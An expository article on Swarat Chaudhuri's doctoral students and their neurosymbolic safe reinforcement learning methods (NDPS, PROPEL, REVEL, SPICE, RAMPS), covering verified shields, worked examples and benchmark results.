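# Swarat Chaudhuri's doctoral students and the spread of neurosymbolic safety research

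## The students, their later careers and what they mean by safety

Swarat Chaudhuri is a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and, according to UT Austin's *Biography*, a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. His research draws on both machine learning and formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving facts about programs.

Several of Chaudhuri's doctoral students work on neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a program, a logical rule or a proof. *Neurosymbolic Programming*, by Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, surveys one large family of these systems, in which the computer learns a function from data in the form of a program that can call neural networks as well as ordinary symbolic operations. This approach is attractive for safety because short programs are easier to prove things about than neural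 networks, but often perform worse. A combination might keep most of a neural network's performance while still making it possible to prove something about the system.

### The advising record

Chaudhuri taught at Pennsylvania State University from 2008, at Rice University from 2011 and at the University of Texas at Austin from January 2020. The dates and research topics below come from Chaudhuri's *Curriculum vitae* (2023), and the moves to Meta come from his later list of alumni.

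| Doctoral student | Time with Chaudhuri | Topic | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhinav Verma | Rice 2016–2020, Austin 2020–2021 | Programmatic reinforcement learning | Postdoc at IST Austria; assistant professor at Penn State from fall 2022 |
| Greg Anderson | Austin 2020–2023, jointly with Isil Dillig | Safe machine learning | Assistant professor at Reed College from fall 2023 |
| Chenxi Yang | Austin, from spring 2020 | Formally verified machine learning | Meta |
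| Yeming Wen | Austin, from spring 2021 | Language models for code | Meta |
| Atharva Sehgal | Austin, from fall 2021 | Learning rules from perceptual inputs | Still a student in November 2025 |
| Amitayush Thakur | Austin, from fall 2022 | Neural theorem proving | Still a student in December 2025 |

Anderson's doctorate took about six years, so the joint supervision covers only the second half. He had already published with both advisers in 2019, while Chaudhuri was at Rice. Dillig, who also works on program analysis at Austin, shared a million-dollar National Science Foundation grant with Chaudhuri for provably safe deep learning. A good deal of the work described below is as much hers as his. Rajeev Alur, who supervised Chaudhuri's own doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, sat on both Verma's and Anderson's dissertation committees.

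At the end of 2025, Thakur still described himself as Chaudhuri's student, and Sehgal described himself as a doctoral student at Austin who was visiting Caltech. Neither was on the alumni list in January 2026.

Vijayaraghavan Murali was a postdoc and research scientist in the group, not a doctoral student, from spring 2015 to summer 2018, and then went to Facebook. He co-wrote a 2018 paper with Verma and was first author of the paper on Bayou, a system that writes code. Ameesh Shah, another of Verma's co-authors, took a master's degree with Chaudhuri and left for a doctorate at Berkeley. The earlier doctoral graduates are Roberto Lublinerman, who finished at Penn State in 2012 and joined Google, and Yanxin Lu and Yue Wang, who studied at Rice and joined Facebook in 2018. Lydia Kavraki co-advised Wang.

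### What they set out to do

Verma and Anderson both start from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, observes what changed and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In most current work, the policy is a neural network.

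In *Research Statement*, Verma names trustworthy AI as his goal and identifies four drawbacks of neural models. They are hard to interpret, so people struggle to audit or debug them. They are hard to verify formally because they are often too large for automated reasoning tools and lack the abstractions those tools rely on. Training them is so unreliable that the random starting weights can determine whether the learner finds a useful model. They also lack domain awareness, meaning a designer has no good way to give the learner commonsense knowledge about its task.

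His remedy is to have the learner produce, at least in part, a program in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. For driving, the designer might include the standard feedback controllers of control engineering. The resulting programs are readable by people and small enough for verification tools to handle. The building blocks also stabilize training, and the designer can supply knowledge through the choice of language. Other researchers have techniques for each drawback individually, but Verma argues that a neurosymbolic model can address all four at once.

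That is a strong claim, and much of it depends on the language, because someone has to know which building blocks the task needs. Control engineers know from decades of work what steering a car requires, but for many other tasks, such as recognizing a pedestrian, nobody could write down a suitable set, and the supposed advantage becomes a burden on the designer. Verma considers the design of such languages an open problem. He also has regulators in mind, who increasingly want to know how an automated system reached its decision. The applications he lists include collision avoidance on a simulated F-16, treatment plans for sepsis and models for financial markets.

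Greg Anderson of Reed College has a narrower stated aim, which is to develop techniques for making deep learning systems safer and more robust, with a special interest in neurosymbolic learning. His dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023), presents a series of methods for keeping an agent safe while it learns, and acknowledges that the guarantee weakens as the environment becomes less familiar or more complex. The guarantee is absolute when the designer can approximate the environment in advance, but safety holds only with high probability when the agent has to learn how the environment behaves as it goes along. The most scalable method gives up more of the symbolic structure and so provides less assurance.

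Yang worked on guaranteeing the performance and safety of systems that contain learned components. Thakur is interested in programs that come with proofs of correctness, which he considers essential if AI is to write industry-grade code. Wen described his research as getting models to generate code with human-like efficiency, a goal of capability rather than safety. Chaudhuri has written about AI policy for a general audience, including a piece with Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT on the 2023 US executive order on AI safety. From 2021 he taught an undergraduate course called Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence.

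### Specifications and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means trying to prove that the system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Testing can only sample those cases, and sampling is unreliable for neural networks because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the label a network assigns it.

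Anderson turns this weakness into a specification called local robustness. It consists of a region of inputs and a label, and a network meets it if every input in the region receives that label. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to handle them together. Abstract interpretation does this by computing with sets, such as intervals, instead of single values. If a program computes 2*x* + 1, the calculation takes two lines:

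*x* lies in [−1, 1]  
2*x* + 1 lies in [−1, 3]

This covers every *x* in the range at once. The same steps will carry an interval through a whole network. One of Anderson's examples is small enough to follow by hand. It takes a single number *x* and computes two intermediate values,

$$h_1 = \max(x - 1,\ 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(2x + 1,\ 0),$$

and from these a score for each of two labels:

$$\text{score}_0 = 2h_1 + h_2 + 1, \qquad \text{score}_1 = -h_1 + h_2 + 2.$$

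The predicted label is the one with the higher score. Suppose the specification requires label 1 for every *x* in [−1, 1]. Over that range *x* − 1 is never positive, so *h*₁ is 0, and *h*₂ lies in [0, 3]. Interval arithmetic puts the score for label 0 in [1, 4] and the score for label 1 in [2, 5], and the proof fails because these ranges overlap.

Yet the specification is true. Both scores contain the same *h*₂, so the score for label 1 is always exactly one point higher, but the intervals don't record that the two scores rise and fall together. The sets used in abstract interpretation always contain every value that can occur and usually some that cannot, so a successful proof is reliable, while a failed one may only mean that the sets were too crude. Here it is enough to split the range of *x* into strips narrower than half a unit and treat each separately. Another solution is to replace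 intervals with shapes that can record how two quantities depend on each other. A proof can also fail because the specification is false. At *x* = 2 the scores are 8 and 6, so no refinement can prove the specification over the wider range [−1, 2].

It is hard to choose by hand where to split a region and which shapes to use. Charon, a tool that Anderson built with Shankara Pailoor, Dillig and Chaudhuri, uses machine learning on example problems to improve how it makes these choices in a proof. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients. If it finds none, it attempts a proof, and if that fails too, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half. On a set of image-classification problems, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, an earlier tool that splits regions by a fixed hand-written strategy, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, which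 adapts a classic linear-programming method. Much of the gain came from refuting false specifications. Of 585 problems, Charon refuted 123, Reluplex one and ReluVal none.

The largest networks in that comparison were tiny, though, with nine layers of 100 or 200 units. Anderson spends the rest of the dissertation on methods that avoid analyzing the network, in large part because it is hard to prove things about much bigger ones. These methods rely on a shield, a component that checks each action the network proposes and replaces any it cannot show to be safe.

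### Safety and alignment

For an agent that acts over time, Anderson defines safety with a set of unsafe states. A run of the agent fails the moment it enters one of them, and the run ends there. Write *R*(π) for the reward that a policy π collects on average, with later rewards counting for less, and *C*(π) for the probability that a run under π ends in an unsafe state. Safe reinforcement learning is then the problem

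$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le \delta,$$

where δ is a level of risk that the designer picks in advance. When δ is zero, Anderson speaks of verified reinforcement learning. The reward has to be in there because safety alone is cheap: a car that never leaves the garage satisfies most specifications one could write for it.

The constraint above applies only to the finished policy. But reinforcement learning learns by running a long series of unfinished policies, and on a physical robot those runs can also do damage. Safe exploration is the stricter requirement that every policy used during training also stay within δ. Even at δ = 0.001, a training process with 10,000 runs could produce about ten failures on average, which may be fine in a simulator but probably isn't on a road. This is the reason for aiming at δ = 0 and doing the work a proof requires.

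Specifications can also require that something happen. Yue Wang's dissertation dealt with "safe-reachability objectives", where a robot must reach a goal while avoiding danger. Verma describes using requirements about the order of events to guide an agent that rarely receives a reward. Safety in this group's technical work still means meeting a requirement that someone has written down. Anderson assumes that the set of unsafe states is known before training starts.

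Alignment is the separate question of whether a system has the goals people intended. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, comes close to it in passing when he describes rewards as the way "we try and communicate our intent" to the machine. That communication can go wrong, and solving the optimization problem above would not reveal the error, because the reward is taken as given. For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward for each parcel it puts down and have a specification never to enter the stairwell. It might learn to drop every parcel at the nearest door. A proof that it stays out of the stairwell would still be valid, even though the robot was pursuing the wrong goal. Conversely, a robot with exactly the intended goal may fall down the stairs because it is clumsy.

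A specification is also an attempt to put an intention into symbols, so it can be wrong too, and a proof doesn't help if the designer forgot to mention the second stairwell. But it is usually much easier to say which states a robot must stay out of than to describe everything one would like it to achieve, and other people can read and correct a list of forbidden states. A shield's protection also doesn't depend on alignment, because if its proof is sound and its assumptions about the surroundings hold, it will block a forbidden action whatever objective the network has learned.

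## Policies written as programs and shields proved safe

Verma's first approach left the neural network out of the finished system. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) developed a method that learns a short program for driving a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The program reads the car's 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and steering.

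### Imitating a network with a program

The designer first writes a sketch, a grammar that fixes the program's general form but not its details. For driving, the sketch allows PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers and if-then-else rules for switching between them. A PID controller pushes one sensor reading toward a target. Its output is the sum of three weighted terms: how far the reading is from the target now, how far off it has been over the last few steps, and how fast it is changing. The search must find which sensors matter, how much weight to give each term, and when to switch controllers.

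This is one of the accelerator programs it found, slightly tidied:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then PID(RPM, target = 0.44)
else PID(RPM, target = 0.40)
```

TrackPos is the car's sideways position, with zero at the center of the track, and RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Writing $r_t$ for the engine speed now, the controller computes

$$3.97\,(\text{target}-r_t)\;+\;0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(\text{target}-r_{t-i})\;+\;48.79\,(r_{t-1}-r_t).$$

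So the target engine speed is slightly higher in the middle of the track. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.40, the program's output is about 0.16 there and zero anywhere else. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term contributes −0.49, which lowers the output. Verma (2019) notes in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis* that a neural policy for the same job has three hidden layers of 600 units each.

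Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly because the reward adds up over a whole lap and can change sharply after a small change to the program. Verma and his co-authors therefore used a trained network as a guide. Their algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), first trains a neural network to drive using DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and records what it does over a lap. It then lists program templates, shorter ones first, with blanks for the numbers, and tunes the numbers so that each program's output matches the network's. The candidate that collects the most reward becomes the starting point.

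From there the algorithm repeats a loop. The current program drives a lap, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation that came up, and these pairs go into a growing collection $H$. Among programs with a similar structure, the search then picks the program $e$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{h\in H}\lVert e(h)-e_N(h)\rVert ,$$

where $e_N$ is the network and $h$ is a history of sensor readings. It stops when the reward no longer improves. The growing collection matters because a half-finished program gets into trouble that the network never meets, such as heading for a wall, and recordings of the network's own laps contain no advice for that. When Verma and colleagues left this part out, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish the race. Leaving out the sketch had the same effect. The if-then-else rules, by contrast, hardly mattered on the easier of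 the two training tracks, where programs without them lapped in 61.60 seconds and programs with them in 61.56.

The network was faster, lapping the easier track in 54 seconds and the harder one, Aalborg, in 1:50, against the program's 2:39 on Aalborg. But the program steered much more smoothly. The standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13 on the easier track and 0.25 on Aalborg, against 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. When the two sensors used in the program above failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 meters on the easier track before crashing, and the network drove 21. Each program and each network was then tested on two tracks not used in its training. The programs finished all four runs, and the networks crashed in all four.

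Verma and his co-authors used an automatic prover to prove that if the engine speed has barely moved over the last six readings, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but these are of little use in TORCS because the simulator already clips commands to its own range. Both results describe how the program responds to its sensors, not whether the car reaches an unsafe state, so a program could satisfy both and still drive into a wall. Proving that the car stays on the road would also require a description of how the car moves, which NDPS doesn't use.

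### Letting the program and the network improve each other

An NDPS program depends on the network it imitates. If DDPG fails on a track, the program has no good driving to imitate, and even a good network may drive in a way that no short program can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL to address these problems. Verma and Hoang Le of Caltech contributed equally to the paper.

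PROPEL starts from a program π and adds a neural correction *f*, so that the combined policy is

$$h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s),$$

with λ a small constant. In the gradient step, π stays fixed and DDPG trains *f* to reduce the cost of the combination. This is possible because a network has gradients to follow, whereas a program full of if-then-else rules may have none. In the projection step, a search like that of NDPS looks for the program that best imitates *h*. That program becomes the new π, and the cycle starts again. It is a bit like walking downhill without regard to the path and then returning to the nearest point on it. In his dissertation, Verma treats NDPS as one way to carry out the projection.

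The theory says that after *T* rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best possible program by at most an amount of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{1/T+\varepsilon}+\beta,$$

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias and ε the error of the projection. Errors in the projection don't pile up from round to round, though a poor search still limits how good the program can get. The proof assumes that the cost is convex, which means that a blend of two policies never costs more than the average of the two. Driving can easily break this assumption. Blend a policy that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right, and the result may hit the obstacle.

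The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Hand-written start | DDPG network | NDPS program | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) |
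| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (68%) | 125 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | Crash (92%) | Crash (92%) | 257 (16%) |

NDPS has the same crash rates as DDPG, as expected, since it imitates DDPG. PROPEL does much better, partly because it started from a slow hand-written controller that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, it too failed on several tracks. PROPEL is therefore good at speeding up a controller that already works, but less good at finding one from scratch.

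### The dispute over unseen tracks

The claim that programs transfer better to new tracks has not held up as well. PROPEL's own results were already mixed. Training on each of the five tracks and testing on the other four gives 20 combinations. Counting a combination as a success if no more than half the runs crashed, the programs succeeded in 10 and the DDPG networks in two. Some of the programs that transferred were also very slow. Those trained on Alpine-2 took 222 seconds to lap G-Track, compared with 94 for programs trained on G-Track itself.

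Low speed may be the whole explanation, according to Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They trained neural drivers with the reward

$$\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|,$$

where *V* is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and *d* its distance from the center line. (This β is a weight on forward speed and has nothing to do with the bias above.) The earlier experiments had β = 1. Rajabpour and his co-authors set it to 0.5, so that going fast was worth less compared with staying in the middle.

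On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap. Of those 13, ten finished one unseen track and nine finished the other. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four finished both unseen tracks. They averaged 2:46 on Ruudskogen, compared with 3:20 for the NDPS program.

This refutes the idea that neural drivers can't transfer. It is weaker evidence that they transfer as reliably as programs, because the success rates exclude the more than half of networks that never mastered their own track. The NDPS figures come from the 2018 experiments, not new runs. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that programs would stop transferring if the search became good enough to make them fast, but they did not test this. The programs arguably have an advantage in that the sketch produced a careful driver without anyone redesigning the reward. But if the driver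 is careful only because the search is bad at finding fast programs, a better search might produce a less careful one.

The same study covers two other benchmarks from the literature on programmatic policies. In Karel, a grid world, simple networks were trained on small grids with only the neighboring cells and their last action as input. They then solved four of five tasks perfectly on 100 by 100 grids. On a parking task, neither programs nor networks were reliable. Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solved all 100 test cases, but the networks solved slightly more cases on average.

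Rajabpour and his co-authors still expect programs to do better where a task needs a data structure such as a queue. In their example, a maze with wide corridors, a language model wrote a breadth-first search program that solved mazes of any size, while a recurrent network failed almost completely. But the program could read the whole map and the position of the goal, although the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only the cells around it. The comparison therefore rests on unequal information, which is one of the flaws they criticize in the earlier work.

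Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues give two conditions for generalization in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the study. "OOD", or out of distribution, refers to situations unlike those in training. The space of possible policies has to contain one that generalizes, and the training method has to be able to find it. In the benchmarks they examined, programs and networks both met the first condition, but the networks needed changes to their training to meet the second. This seems right, and it means writing a policy as a program does not by itself make it generalize.

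The specialized search algorithms may be unnecessary for some languages. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) trained networks whose units compute max(·, 0) and translated them directly into programs. Each unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so a small network amounts to a set of if-then-else rules with linear formulas. The translated programs performed at least as well as those from the specialized algorithms, and often far better.

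Programs still have the advantage that people can read them and prove facts about them. In 2019 Verma was already planning to include safety specifications in the search itself, and he gave the example of quadcopters, where any failure is catastrophic. The next system included those specifications and also brought back the neural network.

### REVEL: a network behind a proved shield

PROPEL makes crashes during training rarer but does not rule them out. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri presented REVEL, a system meant to keep exploration safe even in the worst case.

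REVEL needs a description of the worst-case dynamics, written $P^{\#}(s,a)$: the set of all states that could follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. It also needs a shield *g*, which is a simple policy, and an invariant φ. The invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no step can leave while the shield is choosing the actions. With *f* as the neural network, the policy is

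$$h(s)=\begin{cases}f(s)&\text{if }P^{\#}(s,f(s))\subseteq\varphi\\ g(s)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In words, if every possible next state lies in the invariant, use the network, and otherwise use the shield.

Suppose the state is a single number *x*, and the next state is *x* + *a* + *w*, where *a* is the action and *w* is a disturbance of size at most 0.1. States with |*x*| above 1 are unsafe. The shield sets *a* to −0.5*x*, and the invariant is [−0.9, 0.9]. Under the shield, the next state is 0.5*x* + *w*. This lies in [−0.55, 0.55] for every *x* in the invariant, so the shield keeps the state inside the invariant.

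Suppose *x* is 0.7. If the network proposes +0.05, the next state will lie in [0.65, 0.85], which is inside the invariant, so the action passes. If the network proposes +0.3, the next state would lie in [0.9, 1.1] and could leave the invariant, so the shield replaces the action with −0.35, which puts the next state in [0.25, 0.45].

The network doesn't need to be verified, because the argument holds whatever it computes, even if its weights are random. If the system is in the invariant now, both an approved action and the shield's action keep it there, and the same holds at every later step. The check covers one proposed action in one state, which is far easier than proving a property of the network over all states. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verification tools of the time failed to verify even one network from their benchmarks within half an hour.

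Before REVEL, Alshiekh and colleagues had used shields in reinforcement learning in 2018, and Fulton and Platzer had combined proofs with learning in the same year. In both cases the designer builds the set of safe policies before learning starts, and that set stays fixed. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), trains a network first and then extracts a decision tree that is easier to verify. REVEL's code builds on that of Zhu and colleagues (2019), who also started from a trained network and derived a shield from it. Because such a shield is built after training, it can't prevent unsafe actions during training.

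A fixed shield has a different drawback, which the example can show. At *x* = 0.7, an action of +0.15 leads to a state in [0.75, 0.95]. None of these states is unsafe, but the check rejects the action because some of them lie outside the invariant. The wider invariant [−1, 1] would also have been valid here and would have let the action through. When a shield and its invariant are more cautious than they need to be, the network can't try actions that might have been better. REVEL therefore improves the shield as learning goes on, by adapting PROPEL's cycle:

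1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current shield, and combine the two in the policy above. The result is safe because its safety depends only on the shield and the invariant.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by gradient steps. The shield and invariant don't change, so the policy is still safe.
3. **Project.** Search for a new shield that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible and comes with a proof and an invariant of its own.

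The third step is the hard one. REVEL's shields divide the state space into regions and use a linear formula in each. The search splits a region in two and fits a new formula in each half by small gradient steps. Before each step, it finds a box of formulas around the current one and uses abstract interpretation to prove that every formula in the box is safe. If the step leads out of the box, the search moves the formula back in. The search only has to prove the safety of formulas near its route, which takes much less computation than working out all the safe ones in advance.

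The network also learns nothing from steps where the shield overrides it, because its proposed action has no effect. The theoretical bound is therefore similar to PROPEL's, with an extra term that grows with how often the shield overrides the network.

### The ten benchmarks

Anderson and his co-authors tested REVEL on ten simulated control problems, including a pendulum, several versions of driving under a speed limit, robots that must avoid an obstacle, and adaptive cruise control. They compared it with DDPG, which received a penalty for each violation, and with CPO (constrained policy optimization), which is designed to keep the expected amount of unsafe behavior below a threshold. They also compared it with a version of REVEL that kept its first shield throughout.

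DDPG and CPO each violated the specification during training on eight of the ten problems. These are some of the averages per run:

| Benchmark | DDPG violations | CPO violations |
|---|---|---|
| Road with noise | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Car racing around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 118.6 |

The table has no column for REVEL because Anderson and colleagues counted violations only for the two methods without a proof. They proved that REVEL has zero violations under the environment model they gave it.

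REVEL's safety guarantee reduced performance surprisingly little. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten problems. It beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. It also beat the fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin, but updating the shield brought no clear gain on the other six. The benefit of updating was sometimes visible in the agent's path. With a fixed shield, a robot going round an obstacle turned sharply where the shield intervened, while REVEL's path was smooth. In cruise control, REVEL closed the gap to the car in front faster than the fixed shield and braked later without crashing, whereas DDPG and CPO both crashed.

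On eight of the ten problems, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time finding new shields. In the worst case, it spent about seven hours on shields and 16 minutes on the network. These problems have only a few state variables, and the time needed to find shields is a serious obstacle to using REVEL on much larger problems.

### What the proof assumes

The designer has to supply a correct, explicit formula for the worst-case dynamics. Suppose the disturbance in the example can really reach 0.3. At *x* = 0.7 the check still allows an action of +0.05, and the next state can be 1.05, which is unsafe. For the benchmarks, Anderson and his co-authors wrote the formulas by hand from the physics of each simulator, replacing curves such as sines with straight-line upper and lower bounds. This is feasible for a pendulum, but it's hard to see who could write a bound for a car among pedestrians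 that is both true and tight enough to let the car move.

REVEL also needs a shield that has been proved safe before learning begins, so someone must already know a safe way to behave, even if it performs poorly. The proofs in the experiments rule out violations only for a fixed number of steps.

Finally, the list of unsafe states has to be complete. Anderson and colleagues warn that correct specifications are hard to write and that inexpert users may feel safer than they are. Verma has since worked with Tanmay Ambadkar and Đorđe Žikelić on refining specifications automatically, in a 2026 paper listed on ML Anthology's page *Verma, Abhinav*.

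REVEL singles out its fixed model of the environment as its limitation. Two later methods learn the model from data. The first was Anderson's SPICE, and the second was RAMPS, on which he and Verma worked together again.

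## Guarantees from learned models and certificates in training

When an agent has to learn from experience how its actions change the state, a proof can only be about the learned model. The proof applies to the real system to the extent that the model is accurate.

### SPICE: working backwards from the specification

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) presented SPICE in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*. SPICE fits a model to the data collected so far and refits it after each round of training. To check an action, it approximates the model near the current state with a linear formula that includes an allowance for error. It then works backwards from the specification to find which actions are allowed now.

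Their example is a car with a speed limit of 1 that is currently moving at 0.9. An acceleration *a* changes the speed by 0.1*a* per step, give or take 0.01. If the car is to respect the limit for two steps even with the worst errors, then

$$0.9+0.1a_0+0.01\le 1,\qquad 0.9+0.1a_0+0.1a_1+0.02\le 1,$$

which simplifies to $a_0\le 0.9$ and $a_0+a_1\le 0.8$. If the network proposes $a_0=1$, SPICE substitutes the nearest allowed value. Anderson and his co-authors give 0.8, which is right if the car can coast at the next step but not brake. If it can brake, 0.9 is fine too.

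SPICE needs neither hand-written dynamics nor a shield already proved safe, but it allows safety violations. On REVEL's ten benchmarks, it had on average 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than a variant in which a neural network predicts whether an action is safe. The neural predictor did better on three of the ten, and SPICE still had 1,169 violations in the car-racing task, where REVEL provably has none under its hand-written model. The linear approximation is accurate only near the current state, which limits how far ahead SPICE can look. The first policy runs without protection because there is no model yet to check it against.

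### RAMPS: one linear model for the whole state space

Verma and Anderson, both professors by then, developed RAMPS with Verma's students Tanmay Ambadkar and Darshan Chudiwal, without Chaudhuri. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*. Among Anderson's papers listed in ML Anthology, the paper is the first with Verma since REVEL.

Many earlier shields divide the state space into regions and use a separate linear model in each. The number of regions explodes as the number of state variables grows, and Ambadkar and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten. RAMPS uses a single linear model everywhere:

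$$z_{k+1}=Az_k+Bu_k+c+w_k .$$

Here $z_k$ is the state at step *k* and $u_k$ is the action. The learner estimates *A*, *B* and *c* from data, and $w_k$ is the model's error.

Walking robots are not linear, of course. One version of RAMPS accepts this and fits a plain linear regression. The other uses an idea from Koopman operator theory, which is that a nonlinear system can become linear if one keeps track of extra quantities. Suppose a system follows

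$$x'=0.9x,\qquad y'=0.5y+x^2 .$$

The square makes it nonlinear. But if we add a third variable $v=x^2$, then $v'=0.81v$ and $y'=0.5y+v$, and every equation is linear. For a real robot, nobody knows which extra variables would make the equations linear, and a finite number may not be enough. RAMPS therefore trains a neural network to find variables that make them approximately linear.

### Why one step is not enough

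A linear model makes it cheap to predict several steps ahead, and Ambadkar and colleagues use a pendulum to show why a shield needs to. The state is the pendulum's angle θ and its angular velocity ω, and the specification limits the angle. The motor changes the velocity during the current step, but the angle doesn't respond until the step after. In their notation, the effect of the action on the angle is $p^\top B=0$ after one step and

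$$p^\top AB=\frac{3\,\Delta t^2}{m\ell^2}\neq 0$$

after two, where *p* picks out the angle, Δ*t* is the length of a step, *m* the mass and ℓ the length of the pendulum.

Checking only one step ahead can be dangerous. In a made-up example without gravity, the pendulum follows θ′ = θ + 0.1ω and ω′ = ω + *u*, with *u* between −1 and 1 and a limit of θ ≤ 1. At θ = 0.8 and ω = 1.2, the next angle will be 0.92 whatever the motor does, so a shield that checks only that step will accept any action. If the network proposes *u* = 0.5, the shield allows it and the velocity rises to 1.7. The following angle will then be 1.09 whatever the motor does, so the shield has allowed an action that made a violation unavoidable.

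A two-step check computes the later angle as 1.04 + 0.1*u* and therefore requires *u* ≤ −0.4. The motor has to start braking now.

### The error margin and the choice of action

RAMPS estimates the size of the model's errors from held-out data. It takes a value ε that 99% of the one-step prediction errors stay below, and plans as if every error could be that large and in the worst direction. Let $h_0$ be the distance to the limit now and $h_j$ the predicted distance after *j* steps. The plan has to satisfy

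$$h_j\ \ge\ \lambda^j h_0+E_j,\qquad E_j=\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{j-1}\lVert p^\top A^k\rVert_1$$

at every step *j* up to the horizon, starting from the first one the action can affect. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the agent from using up its room all at once. With λ = 0.9, for example, it must keep at least 81% of its distance after two steps.

The margin $E_j$ adds up the errors, including those that grow over later steps. In the pendulum example, the margin is 2.1ε after two steps and 6ε after five, because an error in the velocity now becomes an error in the angle later. With ε = 0.01, the two-step margin alone tightens the requirement from *u* ≤ −0.4 to *u* ≤ −0.61.

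Each condition is linear in the planned actions, so a standard solver can find the plan whose first action is nearest to the one the network proposed. If the network's action fits into a safe plan, RAMPS leaves it unchanged. RAMPS carries out the first action, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again at the next step. A longer horizon avoids more traps but requires a larger margin, which may rule out every plan. RAMPS therefore searches at each step for the longest workable horizon, up to five steps, and uses a backup policy if it finds none. The whole process takes well under a millisecond per step.

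*Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, describes SPARKD, a companion method to SPICE. SPARKD applies SPICE's backward reasoning to a single linear model. It enforces the specification strictly only for the next action, so that the solver always returns an answer.

### Violations during training

Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on the pendulum and four simulated walking robots. They compared it with SauteRL, CUP and P3O, three methods that maximize reward under a constraint on violations, and with a version of SPICE that uses the Koopman model. RAMPS can shield either of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The table gives the average number of violations over all of training.

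| Method | Pendulum | SafeHopper | SafeCheetah | SafeAnt | SafeHumanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SauteRL | 91 | 703 | 183 | 1,221 | 319 |
| CUP | 184 | 673 | 122 | 1,883 | 172 |
| P3O | 173 | 620 | 185 | 1,481 | 183 |
| SPICE, Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | Failed | Failed |
| RAMPS, regression, PPO | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS, Koopman, PPO | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
| RAMPS, Koopman, SAC | 25 | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

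On SafeHumanoid, whose state has 348 dimensions, RAMPS with SAC had 11 violations, against 172 to 319 for the constrained-learning methods, a remarkable result for a method of this kind. With PPO it had 137 or 154, close to CUP's 172, and the 137 has a standard deviation of 134. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the weaker result to PPO, which tends to become unstable when something else changes its actions. They may well be right, but SauteRL and P3O were also built on PPO, and the comparison doesn't include SAC without a shield, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop to 11 is due to the shield. The evidence from SafeHopper and SafeAnt is better, because RAMPS had far fewer violations there than the constrained-learning methods, whether it used SAC or PPO.

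Removing the error margin led to violations throughout training, whatever the other settings. On SafeCheetah, the regression model, though cruder, had fewer violations than the Koopman model because its larger errors widened the margin and made the shield more cautious. It also earned less reward.

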